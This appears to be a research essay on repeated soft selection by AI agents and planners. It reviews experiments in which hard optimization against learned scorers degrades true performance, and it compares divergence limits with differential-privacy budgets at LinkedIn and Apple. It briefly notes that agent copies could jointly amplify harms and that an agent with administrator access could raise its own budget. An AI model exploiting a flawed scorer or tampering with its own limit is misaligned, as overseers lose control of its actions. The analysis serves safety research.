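The evidence for soft best-of-n is modest. Its gain of just over four percentage points in safe completion with either arm error is about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent, and it comes from the better settings of the four that Khattar and colleagues tried. The selection was also much too sharp for the composition theorem to help. For 40 choices with a slack of one in a million, the theorem's saving is large only when the selection strength β is below about 3. If the combined score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gentlest setting has a β of about 7, and those in the table range from about 27 to 980.

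In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found much larger losses in tests on simulated walking robots and a robot arm. Their base policy imitated recorded behaviour. At every control step, a planner generated 256 noisy versions of that policy's plan and weighted each by an exponential of its predicted return over the next 20 steps. It then carried out the first action of the weighted average. The planner is similar to the exponential mechanism, but it averages the plans instead of drawing one at random.

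A scorer trained on pairwise comparisons predicted the return, and the simulator's reward measured true performance. The table shows average true returns over episodes of 150 or 200 steps. Gentle selection applied β = 1/3 to the predicted return, and hard selection applied β = 100.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
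|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights on the noisy plans | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Gentle exponential weights | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard linear weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Hard exponential weights, true reward as score | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

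With a learned scorer, hard selection did worse than the base policy in all five columns. It did worst with the scorer trained on human comparisons, when the arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. That scorer was the most accurate that Bakshi and Bose trained, at 97% on held-out comparisons. The failures seem to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the human labeller could not tell apart. When the experimenters put every pair in its true order, including those 55, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

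The linear weights are the order-2 Rényi rule, which lies between the exponential mechanism and the quantilizer. This rule performed about as well as the exponential rule. Bakshi and Bose found that, within a task, true return depended mainly on how far the weights had moved from the base in KL divergence, and that the linear and exponential rules gave similar returns at the same distance. This is the closest experiment here to a comparison of the shapes of the exponential mechanism and the quantilizer, and it gives little reason to prefer either on average performance.

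The planner also did worse over a whole episode than tests of single decisions would suggest. In 10 of 13 settings, hard selection gained more on average per decision than a cautious rule that knew the typical size of the scorer's errors. But at its worst state, hard selection lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return, while the cautious rule did not lose at any of the 2,042 states tested. A planner that selects at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

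Selection also leads the planner into states where the scorer ranks plans less accurately than it does in the states the base policy reaches. This happened in every setting where hard selection did harm, except Cheetah. Retraining the scorer on the planner's own episodes helped. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from those episodes, hard selection earned 834 instead of 504.

Bakshi and Bose also tried best-of-N at every step, with noisy copies of the base policy's action as candidates. Taking a single noisy action per step earned 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Best-of-16 earned 530 and 375 with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, selection did better than a single noisy action at every N tested, so repeated selection was harmful only when the scorer was poor.

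### Steps compared with whole responses

An experiment that isolates the effect of repetition must keep the base and scorer fixed and vary only how often selection happens. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest. It compared selection after every 16 tokens with selection among complete 256-token responses, using 1,024 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, and measured the lowest of several rewards.

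With four candidates per block, selection by block already scored higher than best-of-16 on whole responses, while generating a quarter as much text (1,024 tokens per prompt instead of 4,096). This is because selection by block can move further from the base distribution. Sixteen selections among four candidates can make a response up to 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, times as likely as under the base distribution, while best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as likely. The KL divergence can reach about 10.2 for selection by block, but only 1.8 for best-of-16.

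The higher reward therefore came with much more room to depart from the base. The comparison does not separate the benefit of selecting frequently from the benefit of selecting harder overall. Because it measures the kind of reward that the methods are meant to raise, it also cannot show whether aspects of quality that the reward doesn't capture got worse.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes a calculation of how large this difference in the number of draws can become. Suppose each of 100 independent symbols is good with probability 0.5, and the goal is 75 good symbols on average. Choosing the better of two candidates for each symbol is enough, whereas finding a complete sequence with at least 75 good symbols takes about 3.5 million draws. Selection at each step needs few draws because every choice multiplies the effect of the earlier ones, which also makes its worst-case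 ratio large.

In mathematical reasoning, final answers can be checked independently of the scorer, because they are right or wrong whatever it predicts. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes beam search, a common stepwise method in which the model writes several versions of the next step, a scorer ranks the partial solutions, and only the best few continue.

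*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results for beam search with five scorers on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The search kept four partial solutions at each step. When the number of continuations rose from 4 to 12, accuracy increased by between 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points with four of the scorers and fell from 67.4% to 64.0% with the fifth. Stronger selection at each step thus helped little, but accuracy did not collapse. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), several studies have found that greedy stepwise search falls short with learned scorers, and some recommend adding randomness.

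Stepwise selection can also work well. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used one scoring method for both single actions and complete responses. Selecting among more actions at each step, up to nine, steadily raised the success rate on two AI agent benchmarks. Selecting among complete responses raised success from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, and from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper tested the two kinds of selection on different benchmarks, so its results can't be used to compare them.

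### Which harms a test can detect

None of these experiments could have revealed a factor near 10^75. The robot's base policy violates a safety constraint in 10.3% of episodes, so violations can become at most 9.7 times as common, however hard the robot selects. Only harms that are very rare under the base policy can increase by a large factor. In 600 episodes, a harm that the base policy causes once in 10,000 episodes would probably not occur.

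A direct test of the (1/q)^n growth would be cheap in a simple simulation. Suppose an agent makes ten independent choices with evenly spread scores, and the experimenters count the runs in which every choice comes from the top half. The definitions give these rates:

| Rule | Runs with every choice from the top half |
|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 1,024 |
| Quantilize the whole sequence, q = 1/2 | 1 in 512 |
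| Best-of-2 at each choice | 1 in 18 |
| Quantilize each choice, q = 1/2 | Every run |

Ten thousand runs of each rule would clearly distinguish the two stepwise rules from the others. For language models, *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a search method that would suit such a test. One setting controls how much text the model writes between selections, and beam search and best-of-N are special cases of the method. Experimenters could vary that setting, keep the scorer fixed and count how often a rare pattern that the scorer ignores appears.

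This would still test only a pattern that the experimenters had thought of. The quantilizer's guarantee covers every nonnegative hidden cost, and no finite set of experiments can measure the worst case over all of them.

Knowing the true reward also makes the softer rules easier to tune than they would be in practice. Khalaf and colleagues' method for tuning soft best-of-n needs examples with true scores, and Khattar and colleagues compared values of β by their true outcomes. Designers don't have such scores when the cost is hidden.

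Bakshi and Bose tested what happens when the person who checks the scorer shares its mistakes. They developed a cautious planner that sets how strongly it selects by comparing the scorer's ranking of 100 pairs of plans with an independent ranking. When the independent ranking came from the true reward, the planner opened the drawer in all 50 runs, even with the scorer trained on human labels, because it did not select at all. When the ranking came from the same person whose labels had trained the scorer, the planner relied on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the ranking came from the other author, the planner barely selected and opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

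## How deployed systems ration repeated choices

Companies that publish statistics about their users also make many random choices over time, because customers keep querying the same records. LinkedIn built a system that makes these choices with the exponential mechanism and counts each one against a budget. The budget limits privacy loss rather than departure from a base distribution, but both are sums of log-ratios.

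### LinkedIn's query budget

LinkedIn's Audience Engagement API gives marketing companies data on what groups of members read and share. An analyst might request the ten articles that chief executives in India engage with most. Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020) explain in *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* that exact totals would be unsafe because the analyst could repeat the query for chief executives who are in India or work at LinkedIn. Any difference between the two answers would reveal what LinkedIn's own chief executive had been reading.

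LinkedIn's system adds random noise to each article's count and returns the ten articles with the highest noisy counts. With the type of noise LinkedIn uses, this is equivalent to running the exponential mechanism ten times and removing the selected article each time. The system also publishes the ten counts, with fresh noise. There may be billions of articles, so it fetches only the top 1,000 or so and drops any whose noisy count falls below a noisy threshold. The threshold makes it very unlikely that an article read by only one person will appear, but a query for ten articles may return fewer as a result.

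Each analyst gets 3,000 units of information and 30 calls a month. One unit pays for one choice or one noisy count, at ε = 0.15. A call pays for a query in which the system doesn't know all the possible answers in advance. The rules give these costs:

| Query | Units | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten articles, ten returned | 21 | 1 |
| Top ten articles, four returned | 10 | 1 |
| Top ten from a known list, where one member can affect many counts | 20 | 0 |
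| Counts from a known list, where one member can affect only one count | 1 | 0 |

The reduction in the second row comes from the "pay-what-you-get" theorem of Durfee and Rogers. Their proof treats an analyst's session as one series of exponential-mechanism choices. A query that stops after four articles never makes the remaining choices, so they reveal nothing and use no units. If all 30 calls stopped after four articles, the analyst would use 300 units instead of 630. The number of calls still needs its own limit because each call adds a probability of about 2 in 10 billion that the guarantee fails.

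Adding up 3,000 units at 0.15 each would give a monthly privacy loss of 450. The composition theorem for bounded-range mechanisms lowers this to 34.9, with a slack of 7 in a billion. The difference matters commercially, since Jinshuo guesses that advertisers would accept a limit of 16 queries a day but not a limit of one.

LinkedIn's engineers chose 0.15 by considering an analyst who repeats a query every day for 30 days, on data that happens not to change, and averages the answers. At that setting, the average reveals the true count about 11% of the time. They chose the 3,000 units through a similar calculation about an analyst who compares two long lists. The total of 34.9 followed from these choices rather than from a limit set in advance. It is a very weak worst-case guarantee, because it allows some outputs to become about 10^15 times as likely when one member's data changes. Rogers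 and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee means little once ε is much above 1, but note that a strict limit might allow an analyst only a single top-ten list.

Before running a query, the system checks that the analyst's remaining budget covers the most the query could use, and refuses the query if it doesn't. An analyst who runs out can reuse old results or wait for the next month. LinkedIn first recorded use without enforcing any limit, and found that a limit of 3,000 units would affect fewer than 7% of analysts and a limit of 30 calls would affect fewer than 5%.

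The justification for renewing the budget each month is that LinkedIn keeps the data for only 30 days. But a record from 15 June stays in the system until mid-July, so an analyst can spend both June's and July's budgets on it. By the same theorem, the limit for the two months together is about 54. And if a member reads about the same illness every month, an analyst can spend each new budget on new records of the same habit, even after the old ones are deleted.

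It is unclear whether LinkedIn's system is still running. In November 2020 it was open only to a set of trusted users. AdExchanger's *Omnicom Jumps On LinkedIn Audience API For Platform Data* reports that the advertising group Omnicom released a tool built on the system two days after LinkedIn announced the system. Rogers (2021) presented the system as a product for outside marketing partners in *Deploying Differential Privacy in Industry*. As of June 2026, LinkedIn lists a private product with a similar purpose, called Audience Insights, but gives no privacy budget for it and does not say whether it replaced the earlier service.

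### Budgets that renew without a lifetime cap

When Apple collects statistics on emoji, new words and other features, it adds noise on each user's device before sending anything. The privacy losses add up as they do with the exponential mechanism, although Apple uses a different method. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the privacy budget by decompiling the software, changing its settings and watching which reports it sent (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

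Each item had a modest ε of 1 or 2, but the software renewed the budget every day, allowing a privacy loss of up to 16 a day across the four features Apple had first announced. One of these did not yet work on that version of macOS, so the actual limit was 6 a day. There was no lifetime cap, so at 16 a day the permitted total would reach 5,840 after a year and keep growing for as long as the user took part.

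Unused budget also rolled over. A user who typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages would send ten reports that day and ten the next, although the daily allowance for emoji was one. The allowance therefore limited the average loss over the long run but not the loss on any one day. Apple could also raise the allowance through a software update. Tang and colleagues found that the daily limit had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone operating system.

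Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* publishes some limits, such as two contributions a day at ε = 8 for learning which websites should play videos automatically. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted converts the figures for six Apple features into daily ε values, which total 54 for someone who contributes the maximum to all of them. This total assumes that someone can link all of a person's reports, so it may greatly overstate the practical risk. Apple removes identifiers from the reports, and Ted expects that accounting for this would give a stronger guarantee.

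Rogers and colleagues put several companies' published values, as of 2020, on a monthly basis:

| Deployment | ε per day | ε per month |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Chrome home pages | 25.6 | 769 |
| Apple, Safari websites | 8 | 240 |
| Apple, emoji | 4 | 120 |
| Microsoft, time spent in an app | 2.74 | 82.2 |
| Google, mobility reports | 2.64 | 79.2 |
| LinkedIn, per analyst | – | 34.9 |

The Google Chrome and Microsoft figures apply to users whose data keeps changing. If a value stays the same, the device sends the same noisy answer again, which reveals much less than a fresh one would. The monthly figures for the other companies are simple sums, except LinkedIn's, which uses the tighter theorem.

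A daily budget can also protect a single day's data better than a monthly budget while allowing a larger total over the month. In Ted's example, a daily ε of 0.2 adds up to 6 over 30 days, twice the monthly ε of 3. The total also grows when reports reuse old data. Each monthly edition of another LinkedIn report, on the skills employers want, draws on five years of data. Ted calculates that a member whose skills stay the same for five years reaches a total ε of 6, compared with 0.3 for a single month's skills data.

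Public information about these choices is incomplete. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, reviewed 42 deployments and found a median ε of 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in academic research. These medians mix daily budgets with one-off releases, so they are a poor guide to anyone's total ε over a year.

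A public registry could make the totals easier to find. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a prototype with 21 deployments. Its form has fields for when the budget resets and whether there is a fixed total after which queries must stop, but only organizations that choose the most detailed of three disclosure levels need to fill them in. According to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, a live version has since launched, and a decision on whether the US standards agency NIST would host it was pending.

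### A KL penalty is a price

Developers who train a language model with a KL penalty also discourage it from moving far from a base distribution, but unlike a budget, the penalty sets no limit on how far it can move. Training maximizes the average score minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the original model. Each additional unit of divergence therefore subtracts the same amount, 1/β, however far the model has already moved, and the model can keep moving as long as the score rises by more than that.

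At β = ln 16, the trading agent's daily KL divergence is 0.28, and the penalty is 0.36 points of score per unit. The agent gains 0.21 a day for a penalty of about 0.10, so the departure is worthwhile every day. The total KL divergence passes 4.6, the logarithm of 100, after 17 days and reaches about 69 after a year of 250 trading days. The penalty never forces the agent to change its behaviour, whereas a total budget of 4.6 would have.

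If training applies the penalty to single responses, an agent that writes 50 responses during a task can accumulate 50 times the divergence of one. Applying the penalty to complete tasks penalizes the total but still doesn't cap it. Sampling methods such as soft best-of-n limit each selection separately. It is unclear whether any AI developer tracks the total over a long task and enforces a limit on it.

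### A running budget for an agent

Such a limit is possible in principle. We derive the following rule from the definitions, modeled on LinkedIn's system. The designers choose a total factor K and give the agent a starting balance of ln K. Before each choice, the agent calculates the largest possible log-ratio among the available actions. If the balance is at least that large, the agent uses the exponential mechanism and subtracts the log-ratio of the action it takes from the balance. Otherwise, it samples from the base distribution for the rest of the run.

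No sequence can then become more than K times as likely as it is under the base, so the expected hidden cost is at most K times what it is under the base.

A low-scoring action has a negative log-ratio, so taking one increases the remaining budget. LinkedIn's system can't restore its budget this way because the actual privacy loss depends on whose data one imagines changing, and the system has to protect every member at once. An agent only has to compare itself with the base distribution, and it can calculate the log-ratio exactly. For a language model, this requires the probabilities that the current and original models assign to each token.

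The refunds make the rule far more useful than a separate limit on each choice. The table adds this rule to the earlier comparison of total gains over the base, for 10,000 choices with evenly spread scores and K = 100. The figure for the running balance comes from a normal approximation.

| Rule | Total gain | Can a run exceed the factor of 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilize each choice | 2.3 | No |
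| Exponential mechanism, slack 0.01 | 43 | Yes, one in 100 |
| Exponential mechanism with a running balance, β ≈ 0.10 | 66 | No |
| Quantilize the whole sequence | 77 | No |

About 60% of runs use up the balance before the end. With these scores, a per-choice quantilizer would get no refunds. An agent using the running balance doesn't have to simulate complete sequences, as it would with whole-sequence quantilizing, but it still relies on the base probabilities after every history.

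### Where an agent differs from a database

LinkedIn can refuse a query without adding to the privacy loss, but an agent in the middle of a task has no equally safe way to stop. If human traders never walk away from a large open loan, walking away has a base probability of zero, and the cost bound doesn't cover it. The rule above therefore falls back on copying the base distribution instead of shutting down.

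Renewing the budget is also harder to justify for an agent than for a private database. A privacy budget protects a particular set of records, which queries don't alter. An agent's actions change the situation in which it makes its next choice, and a loan it took out in January may still be outstanding in June. With a new factor of 100 every month, some year-long sequences of choices could become 100^12, or 10^24, times as likely as under the base. The factor for expected harm stays at 100 only if the agent's earlier choices don't affect the conditions at the start of each month and each harm depends on a single month's choices. This may be true of an agent that works in a fresh simulation each time, but is unlikely to be true of one that trades in a real market.

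Reusing random draws can also backfire. LinkedIn gives the same noisy answer whenever a query is repeated on the same day, so analysts learn nothing new and can't average the noise away. But each time an agent repeats an action, the action has a new effect. If the trading agent with q = 0.2 drew once on Monday and repeated that action all week, it would borrow on all five days in half of all weeks, which is 50,000 times as often as human traders do. With a fresh draw each morning, it would do so 3,125 times as often as they do.

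LinkedIn's guarantee also assumes that analysts don't pool their results. If ten of them did, the limit on their combined monthly privacy loss would be about 168 instead of 34.9. Copies of an agent can cause a similar problem without communicating, because they follow the same scores. If each of ten copies can make an action up to 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, together they could make a joint pattern of actions up to 10^20 times as likely. If a harm depends on many funds borrowing on the same morning, the copies need to share one budget.

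Finally, the agent must not be able to raise its own balance. Tang and colleagues found that anyone with full administrator access to a Mac could raise the privacy balance stored on it. An agent with that kind of access to the machine that stores its balance could do the same.
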